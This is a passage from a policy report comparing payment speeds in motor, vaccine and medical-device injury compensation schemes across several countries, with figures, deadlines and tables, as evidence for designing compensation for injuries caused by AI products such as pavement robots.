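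Easing the burden of proof may speed up payment more when another mechanism supplies the money. A judge deciding on an interim payment has to predict who would win at trial, and a presumption makes that prediction easier. A presumption also helps an insurer that has already paid the victim, because the European Union's directive lets anyone who has taken over the injured person's claim sue under the same rules. In the earlier pay-first example, if a presumption raised the insurer's chance of recovery from 70% to 90%, its expected net cost would fall from 43,800 to 36,600, and it would have less reason to resist paying the cyclist.

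## How fast do motor injury schemes pay?

Car crashes injure so many people that regulators and insurers can publish average payment times, which nobody can yet do for injuries involving AI. Some averages measure the time to first payment, which matters most to someone who can't work and has bills to pay. Others measure the time until the whole claim is settled, which can be years longer. New South Wales in Australia publishes both, and its scheme makes first payments quickly but is slow to settle whole claims.

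### New South Wales after 2017

New South Wales changed its compulsory motor injury insurance for crashes on or after 1 December 2017. People hurt in a crash, including pedestrians and cyclists, can now claim treatment costs and weekly payments for lost earnings without proving that anyone was at fault. Even the driver who caused the crash can usually get up to 52 weeks of benefits. The same limit applies to people with "threshold injuries", such as soft-tissue and minor psychological injuries. People with worse injuries who were not mostly to blame can receive benefits for longer and can also claim damages. They get damages for pain and suffering only if their permanent impairment is above 10%.

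The *2017 CTP Scheme Performance Report to 30 June 2025* (2025), from the state's insurance regulator, SIRA, shows that in the year to June 2025, 69% of people who claimed treatment costs had received treatment under the scheme before they lodged a claim. Another 21% had their first treatment payment within two weeks of lodging. The first weekly payment for lost earnings came an average of 4.7 weeks after lodging.

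Damages took far longer, averaging 35.3 months from lodging a claim to the first damages payment in 2024–25, and 44.6 months for people injured in 2018. SIRA estimates that by June 2025 insurers had paid 79% of the damages they would eventually owe for 2018 crashes. Part of the delay came from a law that made people with an impairment of 10% or less wait 20 months before claiming damages. The state dropped that rule for injuries from April 2023.

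A cyclist with a broken collarbone would do fairly well under this scheme if a car had caused the injury. If the cyclist lodged a claim two weeks after the crash, weekly payments would typically begin about five weeks later, in time to help with the 15,000 in bills due in the first three months. But the cyclist would probably get nothing for pain and suffering, because a collarbone that heals normally is unlikely to leave an impairment above 10%.

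The NSW Government says the 2017 reform sped up the payment of benefits. This is plausible, since the old scheme generally required people to prove fault first, but SIRA's data on payment times start with the new scheme, so they don't allow a comparison. In June 2022 the old scheme still had 2,869 active claims, more than four and a half years after the last accident it covered. That does not show how long a typical claim took, because the hardest claims finish last.

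The *Motor Accident Injuries Act 2017 Review* (2021), an official review by the law firm Clayton Utz with Deloitte, reports mixed early results from a study of claimants' health under the old and new schemes. Soon after their injuries, 37% of claimants in the new scheme rated their health as fair or poor, compared with 59% in the old one. Six months later, the figures were 15% and 20%. The new scheme's claimants were healthier at six months, but they had also started out healthier. The results for pain are more encouraging, because more of the new scheme's claimants had pain at first (97% against 87%) but fewer still had it after six months (47% against 67%).

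Despite fast payment, only 58% of claimants returned to work within 26 weeks of first receiving benefits. The regulator, SIRA, had expected 75%. Some lawyers and insurers suggested that the 20-month wait for damages gave people a reason to stay off work. If so, the rule delaying damages may have undermined the benefit of paying early.

### Why American no-fault insurance became expensive

Several American states had tried a similar idea decades earlier, starting with Massachusetts in 1971. Drivers in these states have to buy personal injury protection, which covers their own injuries. In return for that coverage, they usually give up the right to sue unless their medical bills exceed a set amount or their injury meets a legal definition of serious.

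No-fault benefits can start quickly. In Kansas, insurers must pay within 30 days of receiving proof of a covered loss, and must then pay disability benefits every two weeks, according to *Car Accidents*, a legal guide for consumers. Ordinary injury claims against another driver take much longer to settle. *The Effect of Mandatory Insurer Reporting on Settlement Delay* (2020) analysed a national set of these claims and found that a new reporting duty in 2011 added 58 days, or 19%, to the time to settlement, which implies about 305 days without it. The 30 days in Kansas is a legal limit on a first payment, which people need for expenses such as rent, while the 305 days is an average for a final payment. The gap therefore overstates how much time no-fault saves on the same payment.

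Fault-based claims also left many badly injured people short of money. *The Benefits and Savings of Auto-Choice*, a paper for a US congressional committee, cites a 1991 study by the research organisation RAND in which people with financial losses above $100,000 recovered only 9% of those losses. Many had already received the maximum from the other driver's policy, a limit that driver had chosen.

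Supporters expected no-fault insurance to save money by keeping claims out of court. At first, the limits on lawsuits reduced the number of claims. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, estimated that modest limits halved the number of people who successfully claimed against another driver, and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths of potential claimants. They found little evidence that people inflated their medical bills so that they could sue.

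The savings did not last. RAND's 2010 study *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* found that injury costs in no-fault states were 12% higher than in fault-based states in 1987 and 73% higher by 2004, as Insurance Journal reported. The study attributes most of the growth to medical costs. It also found that no-fault and fault-based states had become more alike in how often people sued, how often they claimed too much and how much they received for pain and suffering, so no-fault states were by then paying for early benefits as well as many of the lawsuits those benefits were supposed to replace.

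It is less clear why medical costs rose so much faster in no-fault states. Doctors may have provided more specialised treatment when a motor insurer was paying. Some of the increase may also have come from no-fault motor insurers paying hospital bills that health insurers would otherwise have paid. Insurance Journal notes that RAND did not measure how much of the cost shifted this way. If the shift accounts for most of the increase, no-fault insurance made driving more expensive without adding much to the total cost of injuries to society.

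The same problem affects the evidence from states that gave up no-fault insurance. *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) found that household spending on car insurance fell 12% after repeal. Drivers also lost some cover, and their health insurers presumably took on some of the bills.

Paying without proof of fault also brings in new claimants. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog criticised one RAND projection for assuming that people's behaviour would not change when a state adopted no-fault insurance. It argued that people who would never have claimed against another driver might claim from their own insurer. The criticism is fair, but the designers of a scheme meant to reach people who currently get nothing should expect more claims.

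No-fault insurance did not end disputes either. Forthright, which runs arbitration for no-fault benefits in New Jersey, closed 11,692 cases in the first quarter of 2024. The average award was $7,488, of which $837 was for lawyers' fees. These disputes are about what the insurer owes, such as whether a treatment was necessary, not who caused the crash.

Michigan had the most generous scheme, which for decades required insurers to provide unlimited medical cover. A 2019 law let drivers choose lower limits and later controlled what hospitals and doctors could charge. Average no-fault claim costs fell sharply in 2022, according to Autobody News' *Michigan's Auto Insurance Reform Law Reducing Costs, Paper Finds*. This suggests that much of the expense came from the size and price of medical benefits rather than the speed of payment.

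New South Wales kept costs down from the start by limiting benefits and restricting damages for minor injuries. SIRA reports that the average premium fell from a wage-adjusted A$935 before the reform to A$536 in 2024–25. It projects that 63% of premiums, before taxes and levies, will reach injured people, compared with 44% under the old scheme. But part of the saving came from people with minor injuries, who get benefits early and can no longer claim damages.

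### Systems that still depend on fault

England and Wales tried to speed up small claims without removing the need to establish fault. Since May 2021, people with road injuries worth less than £5,000 have been able to claim through an online portal called Official Injury Claim. Most of them have whiplash, for which the government sets fixed amounts according to how long the injury lasts. The other driver's insurer decides whether to accept liability, the claimant gets a medical report, and the two sides then agree a sum.

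Even these small claims took an average of 367 days from submission to settlement between April and June 2026, according to Official Injury Claim's *Claims data* (2026). Claimants usually get nothing for the injury until the claim settles, so they wait about that long for a first payment. The average leaves out many of the slowest claims. In those months, 24,961 claims settled and 27,486 left the portal in other ways, including 5,654 that went to court. Another 70,526 had been stalled for an average of 595 days waiting for a medical report.

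New schemes can look much faster than they are, because the easy claims finish first. The portal's first published average was 45 days, but only 436 claims had settled by then (Legal Futures, *More than 90% of OIC claims brought by lawyers, first official figures show*). The average later jumped from around 380 days to 609 in a single month, when lawyers and insurers began to clear old cases (Legal Futures, *Average settlement time in whiplash portal shoots up to 609 days*).

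Ireland's claims are slower and include more serious injuries. Among motor injury claims settled in 2024, the 48% settled directly with an insurer took an average of 1.8 years, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Motor-insurance premiums up 9% in 2024* (2025). The 16% that went through a public body, the Injuries Resolution Board, took 2.7 years, and the 36% that went to litigation took five. The weighted average is about 3.1 years. In the first half of 2025, litigated claims cost an average of €66,100, including €26,752 in legal costs, according to the Irish Examiner's *Motor insurance premiums up as damage claims drive higher settlement costs*.

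Article 22 of the EU Motor Insurance Directive gives the insurer three months from receiving a claim to make a reasoned offer, if it accepts liability and the losses are known. Otherwise, it must give a reasoned reply to each point in the claim within the same period. National law must set penalties for insurers that miss the deadline, and the insurer owes interest if it fails to make an offer that is due. An insurer that disputes fault or causation can meet the deadline without paying anything, by explaining why it disputes the claim.

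Italy goes further for minor injuries. Since 2007, a driver hurt in a collision between two vehicles has usually claimed from their own insurer, which then settles with the other driver's insurer. The driver still has to show that the other driver was at least partly at fault. The insurer has 90 days to make an offer for an injury and 15 days to pay once the driver accepts. If the driver rejects the offer as too low, the insurer must still pay that amount within 15 days, towards the final sum, so the driver has some money while the two sides argue about the rest. But the 90 days start only when the insurer has a complete claim, which must include a doctor's certificate that the injury has healed or become permanent. Someone who needs six months to recover could wait more than nine months after the crash to be paid.

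India's "pay and recover" doctrine helps only after a tribunal has made an award, and the tribunals had a backlog of more than a million claims in March 2023, according to official figures. How long each person waits also depends on how many cases the tribunals close each year, so it can't be worked out from the backlog alone.

| Place and payment | Injuries covered | Period | Starting point | Time |
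|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, first weekly payment | Crash injuries that reduce earnings, regardless of fault | 2024–25 | Lodging the claim | 4.7 weeks on average |
| New South Wales, first damages payment | More serious injuries, claimant not mostly at fault | 2024–25 | Lodging the claim | 35.3 months on average |
| England and Wales, settlement | Road injuries worth under £5,000 | April–June 2026 | Submitting the claim | 367 days on average |
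| Kansas, first payment | Losses covered by no-fault insurance | 2023 law | Proof of loss | 30 days at most |
| European Union, offer or reasoned reply | Motor injuries of any severity | Current law | Presenting the claim | Three months at most |
| Italy, offer from own insurer | Drivers' minor injuries | Current law | Complete claim, with medical certificate | 90 days at most |

The averages are based on claims that reached payment, whereas the legal limits are rules insurers are supposed to follow. The injuries also differ. A Kansas insurer may be paying one hospital bill, while an Australian damages payment may cover a lifetime of lost earnings.

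### What makes payment faster

Removing the question of fault clearly speeds up payment, but it doesn't explain all of the speed in New South Wales. The scheme paid regardless of fault from the start, yet in its first 19 months the first weekly payment took an average of 10.7 weeks. The average then fell every year until it reached 4.7 weeks.

Deadlines probably explain some of that improvement. Insurers have 28 days from the claim to decide whether they are liable and another 10 days to start weekly payments. An insurer that misses the first deadline counts as having accepted liability for the benefits. This rule removes the advantage insurers gain from delay in an ordinary claim. SIRA enforces the rules and took 24 regulatory actions against insurers in 2024–25, including one civil penalty.

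Payment speed also depends on how well insurers run their claims departments. All the insurers in New South Wales work under the same law, but average waits for a first weekly payment ranged from 3.6 weeks at Allianz to 5.7 at QBE. One common cause of delay was working out how much the claimant had earned before the crash. Clayton Utz recommended that insurers start interim payments as soon as they knew someone qualified for weekly payments, and work out the exact amount later.

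Some of the improvement may not be real. By 2020, 91% of first weekly payments came within 13 weeks of the claim, up from 80% in 2018. But Clayton Utz warns that these figures include only people who have been paid, so the most recent years leave out more people who are still waiting. The 4.7-week average for 2024–25 may have the same problem.

Fixed tariffs seem to speed up payment less than one might expect. About 96% of new claims on the English portal include an injury with a fixed price, yet the average claim still takes a year. A tariff sets the payment for a three-month neck injury, but somebody still has to decide how long the injury lasted, and English law forbids settling a whiplash claim without medical evidence. Tariffs may do more to reduce costs. The Central Bank of Ireland (2025) reports that claims settled under newer guidelines on awards cost 8% to 33% less, depending on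 how they were settled, than similar claims settled in 2020 under the old guidelines.

Claims with lawyers take longer. On the English portal, people without a lawyer settled in about 170 days in spring 2026, while people with one took around 400. Since the portal opened, the average tariff payment has been £750 without a lawyer and £748 with one, so people with lawyers do not appear to have had worse injuries. But insurers fully accepted liability in 89% of claims without a lawyer and only 76% of those with one. People may be more likely to hire a lawyer when their claim is disputed than when it is simple. Law firms also leave many claims untouched for months, which lengthens the average even when nothing is in dispute.

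The Insurance Research Council's *Countrywide Patterns in Auto Injury Claims* reports that American claimants with lawyers wait longer and receive less after expenses than those without. But the insurance industry funds this research, and Savych and Neumark found that lawyers substantially raised benefits in workers' compensation. A scheme that discouraged lawyers would probably close claims faster, but some people would accept less than the law allows. In New South Wales, insurers changed about a fifth of the decisions that claimants asked them to review, so a claimant who accepts the first decision can lose money.

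Paperwork can slow payment even when nobody disputes the claim. *The Effect of Mandatory Insurer Reporting on Settlement Delay* found a 58-day delay after a rule made insurers report injury payments to Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people. Medicare may be entitled to some of the money if it paid for the treatment. The study estimates that such delays could cost claimants hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Any scheme that pays first and recovers the money later needs similar reports, but insurers could exchange them after the injured person has been paid.

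### Why a collision is easier to compensate

These schemes are fast partly because people seldom dispute that a vehicle was involved. Insurers in New South Wales accepted 97% of claims for benefits in 2024–25. The most common reasons for refusal were that the person had claimed too late or that the injury had not come from a motor crash. Insurers have reviewed nearly 38,000 decisions at claimants' request since 2017. Only 871 of these (about 2%) concerned whether treatment was for an injury from the crash, while 10,650 concerned whether an injury was serious enough to pass the threshold.

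English insurers disputed causation in 2,074 of the 36,409 liability decisions they made between April and June 2026, or about 6%. In most of these claims, the insurer accepts that the collision happened but argues that it was too gentle to hurt anyone or that the claimant already had a bad neck. Insurers can also remove a claim from the portal over causation, so the 367-day average leaves out some of the claims that would best show how long such disputes take.

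The record of motor injury schemes is therefore good evidence of how quickly the cyclist could be paid while the robot's operator and its software supplier argue over responsibility. It is weaker evidence when the dispute is over whether the cyclist had already skidded on the wet tram rail, since even a no-fault insurer would want to know whether the robot was involved. The cyclist may also have no scheme to claim from. New South Wales is still considering how to insure e-scooters and similar devices, and pavement robots raise the same problem.

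A small increase in the share of disputed claims can add a lot to the average wait. Suppose a scheme pays in five weeks when causation is accepted and in 150 weeks, close to the wait for damages in New South Wales, when it is disputed. If 6% of claims are disputed, the average wait is about 14 weeks, but if 40% are, it rises to 63 weeks. The median wait is five weeks in both cases, so a scheme for AI injuries that published only its median would look as fast as a motor scheme even if two in five claimants waited almost three years.

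## How fast do vaccine injury schemes pay?

The best-known vaccine injury scheme, in the United States, takes two to three years on average to decide a claim, although Congress set a deadline of 240 days. Vaccine injury schemes pay without proof of fault, so their record shows how long people wait when the main dispute is over causation. Causation is usually harder to establish than in a motor claim, because some of the millions of people vaccinated each year would have fallen ill soon afterwards anyway.

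### How the American programme works

Congress created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986. It pays people injured by routine vaccines and protects manufacturers and the people who give the vaccines from most lawsuits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), anyone who wants more than $1,000 for an injury from a listed vaccine must go through the programme before suing. The money comes from a trust fund, which manufacturers finance through a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Like the oil tax, this tax does not depend on how risky the product is.

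A claimant files a claim against the health secretary in a federal court, with a full set of medical records. The Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the programme, reviews the records, and the Justice Department then tells the court whether the government accepts the claim. If it does, only the amount of compensation is left to decide. Otherwise, a special master, a judicial officer who specialises in vaccine cases, decides whether the claimant is entitled to compensation. The law allows no more than eight special masters.

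Petitioners can establish causation in two ways. The easier way is through the vaccine injury table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which the first symptoms must appear. For example, the table covers certain shoulder injuries from the needle if the pain begins within 48 hours. A woman who gets a flu shot on Monday and has severe shoulder pain by Tuesday doesn't need an expert to explain how the needle hurt her. The government can still defeat the claim by proving that something else, such as a fall, more likely than not caused the pain.

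If her pain began on Friday, or if the table doesn't list her illness, she has to prove causation under a test from the case Althen. She needs a plausible medical theory of how the vaccine could cause the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect in her own case, and a suitable interval between vaccination and the first symptoms. European judges accepted similar circumstantial evidence in principle in Sanofi Pasteur. This is much easier than an ordinary lawsuit, in which she would also have to prove fault, but she will usually need a medical expert, and the government can bring its own.

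The table only helps people whose injury is listed on it. GAO's *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2014), a report by the federal government's auditor, found that the health department had added six vaccines since 1999 without listing any injuries for them. People could claim for those vaccines, but each had to prove that the vaccine had caused their injury. The department added the shoulder injuries in 2017, along with Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder) after flu vaccination.

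With a table, the officials who write the rules therefore settle part of the dispute over causation, which would otherwise be argued case by case. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* notes that conditions are on the table for both scientific and policy reasons. A health secretary could lengthen the list out of distrust of vaccines or shorten it out of concern for public confidence.

### Paying without agreeing on the cause

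Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) covers the 1,713 petitions decided from 16 June 2024 to 30 November 2025. Of these, 1,452 (85%) ended in compensation. The government conceded 592 and did not concede the other 1,121 (about 65%), though some of those disputes may have concerned late filing or the severity of the injury. English motor insurers, by comparison, disputed causation in about 6% of their recent decisions.

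Most of the contested petitions ended in a settlement. HRSA says about 60% of all awards come from settlements in which the health department has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A settlement can deal with uncertainty better than a judgment because a petitioner with a 50% chance of winning can accept half the money, while a special master has to award everything or nothing.

But negotiating takes a long time. The 710 settlements in Pearlman's figures took an average of 945 days, or about two years and seven months, with a median of 777 days and a range of 199 days to ten years. The figures exclude conceded claims, which are probably quicker, and claims that go to a full hearing, which are probably slower.

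Petitioners also wait longer than the processing time, because most can't file until their symptoms have lasted more than six months, and the money arrives only after the final judgment. Someone who files seven months after a vaccination and settles in the median time would get a decision about two years and nine months after the vaccination.

The programme pays petitioners' lawyers reasonable fees even when the claim fails, as long as the claim was honest and had some basis. Lawyers can't take a share of the award. This makes it easier to find a lawyer when causation is uncertain, and the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers expects people injured by AI to have difficulty finding one. In the year to September 2025, lawyers' fees and costs came to about $64 million, or 31% of what the fund paid out, up from about 9% ten years earlier. Part of the increase in that share comes from smaller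 claims. The average award fell from about $400,000 to $138,000 over the same period, and a smaller injury doesn't need proportionately less legal work.

Lawyers can also receive money before a case ends. HRSA recorded 88 interim payments to them, worth $9.1 million, in the same year. Its statistics have no column for interim payments to injured people.

### The 240-day deadline

The original law gave special masters 365 days to decide a petition. By 1989, some members of Congress thought the process had become too formal and adversarial. According to a House report that year, Congress had wanted it to be "as swift and uncomplicated as possible". Congress shortened the limit to 240 days and let petitioners leave the programme if they had no decision by then.

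The programme's average has never come close to meeting that limit. GAO examined more than 9,800 claims filed since 1999 and found that most had taken several years. According to the Congressional Research Service, the average in GAO's study was five and a half years, and only about 24% of claims ended within two years. The health department's own target was an average of about three and a half years, more than five times the legal limit. The trust fund held nearly $3.3 billion in 2013, so lack of money did not cause the delays.

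One dispute over causation accounts for much of that record. In the three years to September 2004, petitioners filed more than 4,700 claims, many of them alleging that vaccines had caused autism. The special masters handled the autism claims together through test cases and rejected the theory. This avoided thousands of separate hearings, but every family had to wait for the outcome of the test cases. HRSA's figures show more than 4,300 dismissals in the two years to September 2012, so many families had waited eight years or more for a refusal. Without the autism cases, claims in GAO's study took about three and a half years on average.

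GAO found in 2014 that petitioners rarely used their right to leave the program. In Pearlman's period they voluntarily withdrew 95 petitions, equal to about 6% of the number decided. Leaving doesn't appeal to most people because they would have to start a lawsuit and prove more, and the law limits what they can sue for.

Some petitioners also use the deadline to leave the program and sue the manufacturer. In 2022, hundreds of former petitioners sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancers. Many had filed a petition, waited 240 days and withdrawn. The chief special master refused to pay one lawyer's fees, noting that the lawyer had filed and then withdrawn about 320 cases. At least one petitioner has said that her lawyer encouraged her to withdraw when she wanted to stay. Of the claims over this type of vaccine that were filed from 2006 to 2024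 and have ended, 75% ended without compensation, compared with 14% for flu vaccines. The 75% includes withdrawn claims, because HRSA counts withdrawals as dismissals.

In 2025 a federal appeal court held that people can join the lawsuit against Merck only if they have first filed a petition with the programme on time. This stops people from skipping the programme, but it also gives those who only want to sue a reason to file, which adds to the special masters' work.

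### Why the deadline fails

By 1 August 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions since the programme began, and 26,670 had ended, leaving about 3,400 open. The programme decided 1,307 petitions in the year to September 2025 and received 1,300. At that rate, deciding the open petitions would take about 2.6 years, which fits HRSA's estimate that a decision takes two to three years.

To decide 1,300 petitions a year within 240 days each, the programme could have only about 855 open at a time, but it has four times as many. If eight special masters decide 1,307 petitions a year, another eight would need about two years to clear the excess. The original eight could then keep up if the number of new petitions stayed the same.

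This calculation is optimistic. A faster programme would probably attract more claims, and special masters can't decide a petition while the petitioner is still collecting records. HRSA would also need more reviewers, and the Justice Department more lawyers. The Congressional Research Service lists several changes Congress could make, including raising the cap on special masters, giving those agencies more money, and extending or abolishing the deadline. Abolishing the deadline would remove a misleading indication of how long petitioners wait, but it wouldn't make the wait shorter.

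The special masters recently decided more than twice as many petitions as in the year to September 2014, when they decided 557. But the number of new petitions roughly doubled over the same period, so most of the extra work went into keeping up with them.

### A stricter test for COVID-19 vaccines

People injured by COVID-19 vaccines in the United States have to use a different scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. It covers vaccines, drugs and other products that the government recommends in a public health emergency. The declaration covering COVID-19 products runs until the end of 2029, according to GAO's *Medical Countermeasures Injury Compensation* (2024). The program pays medical costs that nobody else has covered, compensates for lost earnings and provides death benefits.

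This programme also pays without proof of fault, but its test of causation is much stricter. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) explains that claimants need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious injury. Showing that an illness began soon after vaccination is not enough. HRSA decides claims itself, without a special master.

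By 1 June 2026, people had filed 14,152 COVID-19 claims. HRSA had decided 7,407 and found 109 (1.5%) eligible. It had paid 60 people, was still working out the benefits for 45, and found that the other four had no losses it could cover. Another 6,745 claims were still pending.

| Reason for denying a COVID-19 claim | Claims | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records not submitted | 2,944 | 40% |
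| Missed the filing deadline | 2,633 | 36% |
| Standard of proof not met, or no covered injury | 1,457 | 20% |
| Product not covered or not specified | 264 | 4% |

Only a fifth of the denials came from a judgment about the injury or its cause. Without the other denials, HRSA's acceptance rate is 7% (109 of 1,566 claims). That is still very low, but the strict test is not the main reason so many people received nothing.

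The filing deadline is one year from the vaccination, compared with three years from the first symptom in the older programme. A short deadline is particularly hard on people injured by a new product. Someone who becomes ill in March may not learn that researchers have linked the illness to the vaccine until the summer of the next year, when it is too late to claim.

GAO's *COVID-19* (2024) found that a full decision took 24 months on average. Even people whose claims failed the initial eligibility check, often because they had filed late, waited an average of 14 months to find out. The programme received 491 claims in its first decade, then 13,333 related to COVID-19. HRSA officials blamed the delays on too few staff, outdated computer systems and a lack of medical evidence about new products. They have since hired more people and opened an online portal.

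HRSA had decided roughly 3,500 claims by June 2024, about a quarter of all claims, and 8,004 by June 2026. It decided about 2,300 a year between those dates. At that pace, it would need another three years to decide the claims now pending, even if nobody filed a new one.

The health department has been preparing a table of injuries that it would presume were caused by COVID-19 products. In 2024 it planned to publish a proposal by November of that year. In July 2026, CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* reported a new date of November 2026, with public comments until January 2027. So if the table comes into force, it will be more than six years after the first vaccinations. It would help people with a listed injury but not, by itself, those who filed late or could not supply their records.

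In October 2026 the department also announced a wider plan that includes a new research clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better research could eventually make causation easier to prove or rule out. More reports could also bring in more claims, which neither programme has spare capacity to handle.

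### Britain and Canada

Britain's Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme makes a single tax-free payment of £120,000, and claimants can still sue for more. To qualify, a claimant must have received an eligible vaccine that more likely than not caused a disability of at least 60%, according to *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme COVID-19 claim volumes and outcomes*, published by NHSBSA, the health service body that runs the scheme. Because the payment is fixed, the scheme doesn't have to calculate each person's losses, so it avoids the arguments that held up full assessments for the Horizon postmasters.

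Claimants waited an average of 283 days for a medical decision between November 2021 and December 2025, according to NHSBSA's *FOI-03497* (2026), a reply to a freedom of information request. This is much faster than the American programmes, but it mostly measures how long people waited for a refusal. *Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (Dalton, 2025), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, gives the COVID-19 results for April to September 2025. The scheme made 15 awards. It refused 3,419 claims because the assessors did not accept that the vaccine was the cause, and another 54 because the disability was below 60%.

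The average also leaves out claims with no decision yet. On 30 September 2025, 4,882 COVID-19 claims were unresolved, and 1,672 of them (34%) had been open for over a year. NHSBSA says most claims this old are waiting for medical records or information from the claimant.

In April 2026 Heather Hallett, chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic, called the scheme "not sufficiently supportive" and recommended a maximum payment of at least £200,000, with smaller payments for less serious harm, GCN Chambers reports. She also recommended scrapping the 60% threshold, according to Morning Star's *Britain must be better prepared for another pandemic, inquiry warns* (2026). The government responded on 16 October, and ministers promised to reform the scheme, according to Cedar News' *Covid vaccine compensation scheme set for overhaul after Inquiry criticism* (2026).

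Scrapping the threshold would greatly help the people it excludes. Of the 69 claimants who established causation in those six months, 54 received nothing because their disability was not severe enough. As with the American fault thresholds, one percentage point can decide the whole payment. Payments that rose in smaller steps would leave less money at stake at each step. But the reform would not help the 3,419 people who failed on causation, and assessors would have to grade more disabilities.

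Canada's scheme pays for serious and permanent injuries. A private company, Oxaro, ran it from June 2021. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Statistics and data* (2026) shows that the company had received 3,557 claims by 30 November 2025. Its medical board had assessed 1,433 and approved 252, and claimants had received C$21.5 million. Another 852 claims were still waiting for medical records, while only 51 were waiting for the board. Hiring more doctors for the board would therefore have done little to shorten the queue.

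The Public Health Agency of Canada took over the scheme on 1 April 2026 and renamed it the Vaccine Impact Assistance Program. It received more than 350,000 documents from Oxaro, or about 100 for each claim, which suggests how much administrative work it takes to prove causation one person at a time. It also inherited about 2,000 unfinished files. In its *Update on the Vaccine Impact Assistance Program* (2026), the agency acknowledged claimants' frustration with the delays. An outside audit found that Oxaro had complied with its contract but that oversight could have been better, though complying with a contract doesn't ensure quick decisions unless the contract requires them.

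### Comparing the four schemes

| Scheme | Test of causation | Decisions | Successful | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine programme, June 2024 to November 2025 | Presumed for listed injuries, otherwise more likely than not | 1,713 | 1,452 (85%) | 945 days, settlements only |
| US countermeasures programme, COVID-19 claims to June 2026 | Compelling evidence of a direct cause | 7,407 | 109 (1.5%) | 24 months for a full decision, all products to June 2024 |
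| UK, COVID-19 claims, April to September 2025 | More likely than not, plus 60% disability | 3,488 | 15 (0.4%) | 283 days to a medical decision, all vaccines, 2021 to 2025 |
| Canada, June 2021 to November 2025 | Serious and permanent injury from the vaccine | 1,433 medical assessments | 252 (18%) | No published average |

An injury table and a lower standard of proof probably raise the success rate a lot, but the first two rows don't show that they account for the whole difference between 1.5% and 85%. Most claims in the older programme concern flu vaccines, which doctors have studied for decades, and many are for shoulder injuries that are easy to recognise. Lawyers also screen out weak claims because they may not be paid for baseless ones. The countermeasures programme doesn't pay lawyers, so many people file alone, and it received a surge of claims about new products during a bitter public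 argument over their safety.

The British scheme uses roughly the same standard of proof as the older American programme, yet it accepted less than 1% of claims, so the standard of proof can't explain the difference by itself. The kinds of illness people claim for, the evidence they submit and the government's willingness to settle doubtful cases must also matter.

In all four schemes, missing medical records delay claims before anyone considers causation. Hospitals and family doctors hold most of these records and have nothing to lose by sending them, but the records still arrive late. A scheme for AI injuries would probably have worse delays unless it could require companies to hand over their logs, since the companies may have to pay because of what the logs show.

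Surges in claims cause a different kind of delay. A scheme with enough staff for 50 claims a year can't handle thousands, and training medical reviewers takes time. Some of the officials GAO interviewed from foreign schemes had responded to the pandemic by arranging contracts that let them hire quickly. AI injuries could also surge, because one faulty update can reach every robot of the same model overnight.

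People still disagree over causation even when records are complete and there are enough staff. The American vaccine programme does not require proof of fault and uses an injury table, yet the government still contests most petitions. An AI compensation scheme modelled on vaccine programmes, as Tran and others suggest, could face the same disputes. A table could help the cyclist, because a broken collarbone moments after contact with a robot is easy to define, but it would be much harder to write an entry for a suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot.

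### Making a missed deadline cost something

Nobody on the government's side loses anything when a special master misses the 240-day limit. The petitioner only gains the right to leave the program, and the fund saves money if they do. Motor insurers in New South Wales, by contrast, have a strong reason to decide on time, because a late decision counts as accepting the claim.

Copying the Australian rule in full would be reckless. If every vaccine petition had succeeded automatically after 240 days, the fund would have had to pay thousands of autism claims with no scientific basis. Insurers in New South Wales can tolerate automatic acceptance because they accept nearly all claims anyway.

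A more realistic penalty would be an interim payment to every petitioner still waiting on day 240. In the earlier robot example, the money claimants saved covered the cost of mistaken payments as long as no more than about 41% of claims failed. Only 15% of recent petitions in the older American programme failed, so early payments there could be worthwhile, although they would attract weaker claims. Early payments would be very hard to justify in the countermeasures programme, where 93% of claims fail even when the claimant filed on time and HRSA has the records.

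## How long have people injured by medical devices waited?

Some people injured by faulty implants have waited more than ten years for compensation, and many are still waiting. Britain and the United States have standing schemes for vaccine injuries, but neither has a general one for medical devices. Patients usually have to sue, or hope that a government or manufacturer sets up a scheme after the harm appears.

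Injuries from implants, like those from AI products, can be hard to attribute. A manufacturer, its suppliers, a certifying body, a distributor, a hospital and a surgeon may all have played a part in an operation that goes wrong. The harm may appear years later, and an infection, poor surgery or the patient's own health may explain it equally well. The record of implant injuries is therefore a better guide to slow AI harms, such as a cancer that a diagnostic tool missed, than to injuries that happen at a known moment, such as the cyclist's broken collarbone. Evidence is easier to preserve in implant cases, because a surgeon can keep the device after removing it, whereas a company may have retrained an AI system before an expert examines it.

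### Pelvic mesh in England

Pelvic mesh is a net, usually plastic, that surgeons implanted to treat incontinence and support pelvic organs that had slipped out of place. It went on sale in the UK in 1998. Some women later suffered lasting pain and other complications.

In February 2018 the government announced an independent review of mesh, hormone pregnancy tests and valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder that can harm a foetus. The review, led by Baroness Cumberlege, reported in July 2020 that patients had suffered avoidable harm because the health system had not monitored the risks or told them enough to give informed consent. The government apologised the same day. It rejected the review's call for a permanent agency to compensate people harmed by medicines and devices, but said in January 2021 that it was still considering a separate scheme for each product.

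In late 2022 a minister asked Henrietta Hughes, England's first Patient Safety Commissioner, to work out how compensation for mesh and valproate could operate. The result was the Patient Safety Commissioner's *The Hughes Report* (2024), published that February. It proposed two stages:

- An interim scheme would pay each directly harmed patient the same fixed sum, starting in 2025.
- A main scheme would then assess each person's losses and pay more to those with greater harm. It could also cover some family members.

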